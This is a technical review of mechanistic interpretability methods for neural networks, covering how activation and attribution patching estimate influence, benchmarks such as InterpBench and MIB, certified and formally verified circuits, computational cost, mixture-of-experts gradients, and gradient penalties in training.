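Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations of a network may serve equally well if the goal is to predict or control its output. If the goal is to understand how the network works, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

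An estimate of influence can therefore be correct or incorrect only for a specified intervention, such as removing *p* while *q* is present. No experiment can show that *p* rather than *q* is responsible for *y*, because the two are interchangeable in the network. A circuit that contains only *p* is no reason to conclude that *q* has no influence.

Wang and colleagues searched for units whose removal affects the circuit and the full network differently, which can expose such omissions. If the proposed circuit is *p* alone, removing *p* lowers the circuit's output to 0, while the full network still outputs 1. They also tried a smaller circuit for the indirect object task, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But when they removed whole groups of heads, the full model performed much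 better than the smaller circuit because it still had the backup heads.

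## Testing whether the estimates are right

Researchers compare estimates of influence with the results of exact activation patching, check them against a network whose mechanism is already known, and use them to select a circuit whose behaviour they then test. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What each standard can establish

Comparing an estimate with exact activation patching shows how accurate the approximation is, but not whether the replacement value was sensible or what would happen if several units changed together. In the earlier example *y* = min(1, *p* + *q*), where either unit can replace the other, an estimate of 0 for each is correct. But a circuit containing only the units with nonzero estimates would be empty and would output 0 instead of 1.

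If an artificial network's mechanism is already known, researchers can check whether a method finds the units that implement it. The result applies to ordinary networks only if the artificial one resembles them.

The third standard works on any network. The researcher keeps the highest-ranked units or connections, ablates the rest, and compares the output with the full network's. This can show that the kept units or connections are enough for the behaviour, but not how strongly each one influences it, because doubling every estimate would change neither the ranking nor which ones are kept.

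### Networks with a known mechanism

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer therefore knows the correct circuit, including which heads and MLPs carry out each step. However, most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and it has no superposition, so a method could do well on it and fail on a trained network.

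Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The training has three goals:

- The network gives the correct output.
- Replacing a circuit unit's value with its value on another input changes the output as the program predicts.
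- Doing the same to a unit outside the circuit leaves the output correct.

An earlier training method lacked the third goal. Suppose one unit in the circuit computes the correct output, and two units outside it add *x* and −*x*, which cancel. The network meets the first two goals, but replacing the value of only one of the outside units changes the output, so the intended circuit isn't the whole mechanism.

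Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks, measuring how well each separated the connections in the circuit from all others. ACDC did significantly better than edge attribution patching (EAP) and both versions of subnetwork probing. A randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than a randomly drawn score for subnetwork probing on whole units about 74% of the time. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several inputs, was not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

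EAP may have done poorly partly because of how these networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every replacement test on the validation data. If this training puts gradient methods at a disadvantage, their failure on these simple networks doesn't imply that they will fail on large language models, although Gupta and colleagues suggest that any method that fails on the simple networks will.

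The correct circuit also depends on the type of intervention. Training replaced units' values with values from other inputs. Units outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation either, but some did under zero ablation. The networks are also very small (the one for indirect objects has six layers with four heads each), and each performs only one task.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

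Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for methods that had mostly been compared on one or two tasks. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has two tracks. One tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find where a network stores a particular variable. Both use four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
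| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the correct name | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | About 75,000 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the colour that the prompt has just stated | 260 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer school science questions, easy or challenging | About 7,500 |

The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and a small transformer trained, like those in InterpBench, to follow a known circuit for identifying indirect objects. The benchmark fixes the corrupted inputs for each prompt, so all methods are tested on the same inputs. Anyone can submit results to its public leaderboards, which use a private test set.

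For ordinary models, the circuit track measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m* of circuit − *m* of empty circuit) / (*m* of full model − *m* of empty circuit)

Here *m* is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark calculates this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plots faithfulness against size. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

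CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds units that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more closely, including the effects of units that harm the task, so 0 is best. If circuits of almost every size had a faithfulness of 1.2, perhaps because they left out the negative name movers, CPR would be about 1.2 and CMD about 0.2. If faithfulness were 0.8, CPR would be about 0.8 and CMD would still be about 0.2.

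Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half of each area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections, and only 2% comes from circuits with up to 2% of them. ACDC's larger circuit for the indirect object task has 443 of 32,923 connections, or about 1.3%, so it falls in the range that contributes only 2% of each area. Suppose a method's circuits failed completely up to a size of 2% but were perfect from 5% upwards. Its CMD would still be only about 0.03, compared with about 0.75 for a method whose circuits fail until they include the whole model.

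### Which methods found the best circuits

The table gives some of the results. The first column of scores is for the known circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other columns give CMD.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, ARC (challenging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
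| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned masks on connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

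Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask-optimisation methods are best at finding circuits, and that EAP-IG with mixed inputs does best on average. But they could run mask optimisation only on the smaller models, because it needs too much memory on larger ones. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP also disappears on the challenging science questions.

Information flow routes use no interventions and include a connection if one unit's output is similar to the next unit's input. In most cases, this gave better circuits than random scores but worse ones than EAP. Selecting whole units also worked badly, at least partly because each unit counts as all of its outgoing connections, so the circuit quickly becomes large.

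Exact patching was the best method for GPT-2 small, but much worse than its approximations for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change at once. The results don't show which explanation matters more, but in either case, an estimate that closely matches exact patching won't necessarily produce a good circuit.

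The known-circuit and CMD tests can also rank methods differently. When EAP used averages as replacement values instead of activations from the corrupted input, its known-circuit score rose from 0.73 to 0.78, but its CMD for GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. The CMD test ablates connections with activations from the corrupted input, so it favours methods that do the same. The known-circuit score comes from only one model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

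### Finding where a network stores a variable

The benchmark's second track starts from a simple algorithm that the model might follow. For example, the algorithm for "17 + 25" has a variable for whether to carry the one. A researcher proposes that certain features in the model hold this variable and replaces their values with the values they take on "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of such interventions that give the predicted answer.

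Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the algorithm's predictions, usually had the highest average across layers. For the correct answer's position in the easy science questions, the averages in Gemma-2 were 76% for DAS, 63% for neurons (the individual numbers in a layer's activation), 54% for sparse autoencoder features and 43% for the whole activation. So the autoencoder features were not better than neurons. Even with a high score, a learned direction may work through a dormant pathway, as discussed earlier.

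No method convincingly found the carry variable. Gemma-2's results were at chance, and DAS averaged 54% in Llama-3.1. The models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a later competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. In the variable track, learned nonlinear functions improved results substantially. That fits the idea that some variables are stored nonlinearly, but a more flexible function could also make it easier to fit a variable that the model doesn't use.

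### Faithfulness scores and circuits that change

Small choices in the ablation can change a circuit's faithfulness. In the original two-unit example (B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A), suppose again that A is 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half. The circuit contains only the path through B, and the direct path carries A's average of 1. On the input where A is 2, the circuit gives 4 and the full network gives 5. The score now depends on how we define the empty circuit:

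| How everything is ablated | *y* of empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both send their averages (1 and 0.5) to *y* | 2.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 = 60% |
| A is set to its average and B recomputes | 1 | 3 / 4 = 75% |

Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores for published transformer circuits are highly sensitive to the details of the ablation. The choice of corrupted input also matters, as in activation patching. Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if their ablations match, which is a good reason for the benchmark to standardize the ablation.

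The circuit can also change when the prompts change. In a separate 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues treated the prompts as a sample and the circuit as a statistical estimate made from it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased, even though they described the same behaviour. A high score for one circuit therefore doesn't mean that the method would select the same units from reworded prompts.

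Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

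Anani and colleagues try to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when a few examples change. Their procedure works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Make 1,000 smaller data sets by deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Find a circuit for each of them.
3. Keep a unit or connection if its share of the circuits is above a threshold *τ*, and reject it if its share is below 1 − *τ*.
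4. Leave out everything in between as unstable.

The number of added, removed or substituted examples that the guarantee covers is

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

In most of the vision experiments, *p* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.95, so *r* is 1. If one example changes, 60% of the smaller data sets don't contain it and are unaffected, so a unit's share can fall by at most 0.40. A share above 0.95 stays above 0.55, still a majority. If two examples change, only 36% of the smaller data sets are unaffected, and the share could fall to 0.31. Covering five changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time.

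According to the theorem, the decision about each kept or rejected unit stays the same, with 99.9% confidence. This seems too strong, because the formula only guarantees that a kept unit remains in a majority of the circuits, not that its share of them stays above *τ*. Suppose a method selects a unit whenever at least one of six particular examples remains. The unit's share is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953, so the procedure keeps it. After one of the six is removed, the share is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922, and the procedure leaves the unit out as unstable.

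The procedure made circuits smaller. In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, the circuit for indirect objects used 12.9% of the connections instead of 30%, and both the smaller and the larger circuit got every test prompt right. In the image classifier ResNet-101, circuits for single classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the units, while the ordinary method reached 83% accuracy with 70% of the units.

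The accuracy figures for images need some caution because Anani and colleagues test a class's circuit only on pictures of that class. A circuit that labelled everything a crocodile would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On one set of difficult pictures, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%. The circuits may have isolated features of the class, as Anani and colleagues argue, but they don't reproduce the full network's behaviour.

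A stable estimate can also be wrong. If attribution patching underestimates the effect of a saturated attention head on every prompt, the head will be missing from nearly all 1,000 circuits, and the procedure will reject it with high confidence.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A circuit may match the full network on every tested input but differ on nearby inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out with verification software, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and prove that their outputs differ by at most a tolerance *δ*. They prove this either for every small change to a few chosen images or for every value that the units outside the circuit can take as the input varies within a given range.

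They built circuits by removing units one at a time. The ordinary version checked the tolerance only on sample images, while the proven version removed a unit only if the software could verify the result. The table shows how many ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the images:

| Network | Units | Ordinary circuits that passed | Average time for a proven circuit |
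|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

All the proven circuits passed, as their construction guarantees, and on average they were only about one to three units larger than the ordinary ones. The ordinary circuits took less than a second to find. For the three classifiers, the proof covers only the score of the correct class, so another class could still score higher in the circuit.

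Hadad and colleagues also ask when a circuit is as small as possible. Removing units one at a time doesn't always produce the smallest circuit. Suppose three units compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x*) and *x*, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. For *x* between 0 and 1, the output is *x*. Removing any one unit changes the output, but removing the first two together doesn't. ACDC could miss a smaller circuit for the same reason, since it also tests one removal at a time.

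They prove that this can't happen if adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their combined test has this property, but only if the values that different units take on different inputs could also occur together on a single input. Real networks may often violate this condition. In the earlier example of two neurons whose activations stay within a circle, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, but (1, 1) never does. The proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't depend on this condition, so the proof holds even when the circuit contains unnecessary units.

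The largest of these networks has 72 units, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and more than 32,000 connections. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Certified circuits scale to much larger networks because they only require running an existing method on different samples, but their guarantee covers which units the method selects, not whether the selected circuit matches the network.

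## How the cost grows with the size of the network

Larger networks have more units to test, and each run takes longer. If a network's width and depth both double, it has about eight times as many weights, so a run takes about eight times as much computation. It also has four times as many neurons, so activation patching of every neuron on the same prompt takes about 32 times as much computation. Attribution patching takes three passes for one metric in a network of any size, so the computation it requires grows only about eightfold.

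### Counting units, pairs and paths

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in total. A neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer, and there are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer. At one token position, this gives

66 × 3,072² ≈ 623 million pairs

If we count each neuron separately at each token position, a 100-token prompt has 100 times as many neurons and 5,050 times as many pairs, about 3.1 trillion. The factor is 5,050 rather than 10,000 because a neuron can't influence anything at earlier positions.

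Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. These form about 7 × 10¹⁸ ordered pairs. The first member of a pair can influence the second only if it is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier token position, which is true of about a quarter of the pairs. This leaves roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ possible influences on a single prompt. Storing a two-byte number for each would take almost 4 million terabytes.

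A network has far more paths between units than pairs of units. A path from a neuron in GPT-2 small's first layer to one in its last can skip each of the ten layers in between or go through any one of that layer's 3,072 neurons. That makes 3,073¹⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁴, paths at one token position, without counting attention. Even if the units are attention heads, with 12 per layer, there are about 138 billion paths between a head in the first layer and one in the last. Path patching therefore always requires a way to choose which paths to test.

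### One pass per sender or one per receiver

Measuring all pairs takes one run per sender rather than one per pair. The rest of the network recomputes after an intervention on a sender, so a single run shows that sender's total effect on every later unit. A single backward pass from a receiver gives first-order estimates of every earlier unit's effect on that receiver.

The earlier example with C shows this (C = A, B = ReLU(A + C − 1) and *y* = 3B + A, with A at 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one). The table gives the true effects of setting each unit to its corrupted value:

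| Unit changed | Change in C | Change in B | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −3 | −11 |
| C | | −2 | −6 |
| B | | | −9 |

One intervention gives a whole row of the table, and one backward pass estimates a whole column. For the *y* column, the estimates are −14, −6 and −9. Filling in the table takes three interventions or three backward passes.

Measuring all pairs generally takes about one pass per unit on each prompt, whether the researcher uses interventions or gradients. Attribution patching takes little computation for one target, but each additional target requires another backward pass. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so exact interventions measure all pairs with less computation, and more accurately. Gradients take less computation when there are many senders and few receivers. A researcher can also reuse them for other replacement values, whereas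 each new value requires another intervention.

Running one backward pass from the sum of several receivers gives only their combined response, so a sender that raises one receiver by 5 and lowers another by 5 would appear to have no effect.

Single connections are more expensive. A sender's direct effects on all later units can still share one run, if each later unit records its new value but passes on its clean one. But to find out how much each connection matters for the output, path patching needs a separate run for every connection. The next table gives the number of passes for neurons in GPT-2 small at one token position, not counting the runs that record the clean and corrupted activations:

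| Measurement | Exact | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of every neuron on one metric | 36,864 forward passes | 1 backward pass |
| Total effect of every neuron on every later neuron | 33,792 forward passes | 33,792 backward passes |
| Effect of every connection on one metric | 623 million forward passes | 1 backward pass |

At a thousand forward passes per second, the exact measurements in the second row would take about half a minute, and those in the third about a week.

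The third row lists the single backward pass used by edge attribution patching (EAP), which also has to calculate a score for each connection. The scores that Knittel and Pfister calculate from weights and variance need no backward pass, but they cover only direct influence. Calculating them for all 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small takes about 480 billion multiplications, roughly as many as running the model on 4,000 tokens.

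*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, another alternative to interventions. The computation it requires grows with *L*(*L* − 1)/2, the number of pairs among the *L* locations under study, so whether it requires less computation than EAP-IG depends on how many locations the researcher includes.

### Prompts, token positions and memory

All these counts are for one pair of prompts. Averaging the total effects in the second row over 120 pairs would take about 4 million runs.

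Doubling the length of a prompt doubles the number of runs needed to patch every neuron at every position, and each run takes at least twice as long. For the 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, the runs would process about 2.8 trillion tokens, comparable to the amount of text used to train a large language model. Attribution patching needs only about twice as much compute when the prompt length doubles, or slightly more because of attention.

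Gradient methods need more memory, however, because the backward pass uses activations from the forward pass. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's neuron activations would take up 5.4 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens and 86 gigabytes for 16,384 tokens. The weights and attention layers need memory too. To save memory, researchers can store some of the activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass, but this takes more time.

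More accurate gradient methods also multiply the number of passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that a Hessian-vector correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, and that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

### Long reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *TRACE* (2026) reports average lengths from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, although the two figures come from different experiments. Each token is a possible target, so estimating what influenced every token separately would take 5,199 backward passes for a QwQ-32B chain of average length. Summing the tokens' log-probabilities reduces this to one pass, but the result no longer shows which token a unit influenced.

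An intervention can also change the text a model generates, so that later tokens depend on different text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) avoids this by keeping the text fixed. It studies how the tokens in a prompt and reasoning trace influence models with up to 8 billion parameters that process images and text. Each model generates a trace of up to 2,048 tokens once, and the experiments then measure how changes affect the likelihood of that trace. This makes the runs comparable but leaves out any influence that works by changing what the model generates.

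Memory limits can also determine which traces researchers study. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) limited models to 16,384 tokens. For several models, including Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, it analysed only traces that improved on answering without reasoning and fit in memory. Longer traces need more memory, so the results may describe shorter traces better.

Activation patching is also difficult because two reasoning traces rarely match token by token. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using artificial problems whose clean and corrupted reasoning chains have the same length. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead patches activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. As a control, it also patches in activations from a different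 question. If those activations still help, they must carry something more general than the first question's numbers or names.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The effects of single units don't show which set of units forms the smallest circuit, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of units. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Even in networks with two hidden layers of at most five neurons, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

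In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any algorithm could avoid such a search. They treated each neuron of a multilayer perceptron as a unit and asked which problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. An algorithm that solved one of them in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

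| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most *k* neurons that reproduce the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons that reproduce the output on all inputs | Believed to be harder still |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose patching produces a chosen output on a given set of inputs | NP-complete |
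| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time |
| Find any circuit that reproduces the output on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |

The fifth problem is easy because it requires only reading activations. The hard problems stay hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit may exceed the smallest one by up to a fixed number of neurons.

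To solve the last problem, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before that point form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

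Some of the hard problems may still be manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the NP-complete ones into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often handles well. They can also limit a search to a few suspected units. Testing every combination of 20 possible backup units on one input takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is.

These worst-case results imply that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is weak, since the methods could also fail because their estimates are inaccurate. The problems in the table also require a circuit to reproduce the output exactly, whereas researchers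 usually accept a small difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing a small difference would make the problems easier.

Hardness also applies only to the search, since measuring the effect of removing one particular unit takes one run in any network.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Command A+, for example, uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters per token, so each run takes less compute than in an ordinary model of the same size. But this design creates a new problem for gradients, because changing an earlier unit can change which experts later layers use.

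Suppose a layer outputs 1 from one expert when the router's score is positive, and 5 from another expert when the score is negative. If an intervention moves the score from 0.5 to −0.5, the output rises by 4. But the slope is zero on both sides of the switch, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is zero, no matter how many points the researcher averages over.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They replaced experts at two or three layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, models with 35 and 26 billion parameters, and compared the estimated change in the logit difference between two answers with the true change. The estimates came from a five-step Hessian-vector correction. Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with the choice of experts in other layers held fixed:

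| Average over 24 questions, in logits | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Error when later experts can change | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error when later experts stay the same | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Holding the experts fixed almost eliminated the error but reduced the average effect by less than 10%. In another test, with the experts free to change, using 20 steps instead of five hardly reduced the error. This is strong evidence that expert switching caused most of the error. However, Xu and colleagues replaced whole experts. Changing a single neuron would probably cause fewer switches, so the error could be smaller.

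Their own method estimates which experts later layers would choose and what those experts would output. On a larger set of questions, its error was 60–63% lower than the five-step correction's in Qwen3.6 and 22–47% lower in Gemma4. But it took more computation than running the edited models directly, so for now it is more useful for explaining the error than for saving computation.

A similar problem arises in training. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language modelling loss scores only the route the model took, so it doesn't directly show whether other experts would have done better.

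Exact interventions are still possible in very large models if there are few units to test. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, each associated with a language or skill. They switched off each group and compared the damage with the effect of switching off random groups of the same size. The whole study took less than 30 hours on one Nvidia B200 GPU. Switching off the Arabic group raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and did much less damage to other languages. No other group's effect was clearly specific to its language or skill. The results don't identify which neurons within a group are responsible for its effect.

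### The largest models tested

For several methods, researchers have compared individual estimates with exact interventions only on models much smaller than the largest they have run the method on. The table gives the largest published examples identified for each method. AI companies may have run some of these methods on larger models without publishing the results.

| Method | Largest model run | Largest model checked against exact interventions |
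|---|---|---|
| Ablation of expert groups | Command A+, 218 billion parameters | The method is itself exact |
| Attribution patching | 123 billion parameters, every MLP neuron | Qwen3.6, 35 billion (experts); Qwen3-32B (neurons) |
| Hessian-vector correction | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Qwen3.6, 35 billion |
| Guided-AP | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| AtP\* | Pythia-12B | Pythia-12B |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | GPT-2 small, 124 million |
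| RelP | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| Scores from weights and variance | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | GPT-2 XL, groups of inputs only |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not published | Claude 3.5 Haiku, selected features only |

Han and colleagues checked neurons in the 123-billion-parameter model only in groups. The checks on Qwen3-32B covered individual neurons, but only their effects on the output. None of the comparisons in the right-hand column covers the total effect of every neuron on every other neuron, even in GPT-2 small. Measuring these effects exactly in GPT-2 small would take only about 34,000 runs per token position for one prompt.

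## Putting an influence estimate into a training loss

Researchers can also change a network by adding estimates of influence to its training loss. One reason to do this is to stop a model from relying on an input it shouldn't use. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model for predicting hospital readmission that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the training data had received better care.

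Another reason is to separate parts of a network, for example so that a developer can later remove one without damaging the rest. Researchers may also want connections sparse enough to inspect by hand. If a feature depends on only five earlier features, a person can check all five.

The general form is the same in each case:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × Ω(estimated influences)

Ω turns the estimates into a single penalty, such as the sum of their squares, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a model predicts a number *t* from two inputs:

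*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

In the training data, both inputs always equal *t*, so any weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training sets each to 0.5. Suppose we want the model to ignore *x*₁ because *x*₁ won't match *t* once the model is in use. The gradient of *y* with respect to *x*₁ is *w*₁, so penalizing its square gives the loss (*y* − *t*)² + *λw*₁². The only solution with zero loss is then *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1. If *x*₂ predicted *t* less well than *x*₁, the model would have to give up some accuracy to lower the penalty, and *λ* would determine how much.

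### Differentiating a gradient

In the example above, the gradient is just *w*₁. In a deeper network, it depends on many weights and activations, and training has to work out how each weight affects it. Suppose *y* = (*wx*)². The gradient with respect to *x* is 2*w*²*x*, and its square is 4*w*⁴*x*². To lower this penalty, training needs its derivative with respect to *w*, which is 16*w*³*x*². Each update therefore takes four steps:

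1. Run the input forward and compute the task loss.
2. Run backward from the output to the chosen units to get their gradients, and save the intermediate results.
3. Compute the penalty from these gradients and add it to the task loss.
4. Run backward from the total loss to the weights, including through the calculation in step 2.

Ordinary training needs no gradient inside the loss, so it can skip step 2 and part of step 4. The extra work takes more time, and saving the results takes more memory.

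In ReLU networks, a gradient penalty can also fail to train a constant that changes the true effect. In the two-unit example, where B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A, the gradient of *y* with respect to A is 4 when A is 2. If we replace the constant 1 with 1.5, the gradient is still 4, although the true effect of moving A from 2 to 0 shrinks from −5 to −3.5. The penalty can still change the weights that are multiplied together in the gradient.

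Penalising a unit's influence on many later units could require a backward pass for each of them. A faster approach is to multiply each later unit by a random sign, add the results and run one backward pass from the sum. The square of the resulting derivative equals the sum of the squared individual derivatives on average, but each estimate is noisy. For example, if the individual derivatives are 5 and −5, the sum's derivative is 0 when the signs match and ±10 when they differ, so its square averages 50, which is 5² + (−5)².

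### Penalising a forbidden input

Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that penalising the size of all input gradients can help a network generalise. Ross and colleagues penalised only the gradients of inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant:

penalty = *λ* × sum over examples and marked inputs of (gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes)²

They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant inputs should be.

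The logarithm also keeps the penalty from vanishing when the model is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the log-odds of the first rise by 1 per unit of the forbidden input. When the first class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that probability is only about 0.01, but the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is −0.98, so the penalty still applies. At a probability of 0.5, however, the gradients of the two log-probabilities cancel and the penalty is zero. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked best in practice.

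Their main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A network with two small hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. On ordinary digits without squares, it reached 96% in the test. With a penalty on the gradients at the square's pixels, it matched that 96% on Decoy MNIST.

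Randomising the squares is an intervention on the forbidden input, and it no longer lowered the network's accuracy. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the input's real influence and not only the estimate.

In another experiment, images could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule unless Ross and colleagues penalised the corners. They needed to mark about 5% of the training images to switch the networks to the top-row rule, or 0.2% if every training batch included marked images. At intermediate penalties, the networks used a mixture of the two rules.

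*λ* is hard to choose because the validation data often contain the same misleading signal as the training data, so the usual method of picking the value with the best validation accuracy may favour a model that relies on that signal. Ross and colleagues suggest raising *λ* until the penalty is about as large as the task loss. They found that being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but when *λ* was far too large, the network did no better than guessing.

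### Penalising averaged gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, object that an input can matter even when its gradient is zero, because of saturation. Integrated gradients avoid this, but each estimate normally takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with many baselines *x*′ from the training data:

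score of input *i* = average over random *x*′ and *α* of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)

Here *f* is the network's output and *α* is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets a point on the line between the two inputs. One random point per example can be enough, which adds only one gradient calculation to each training step.

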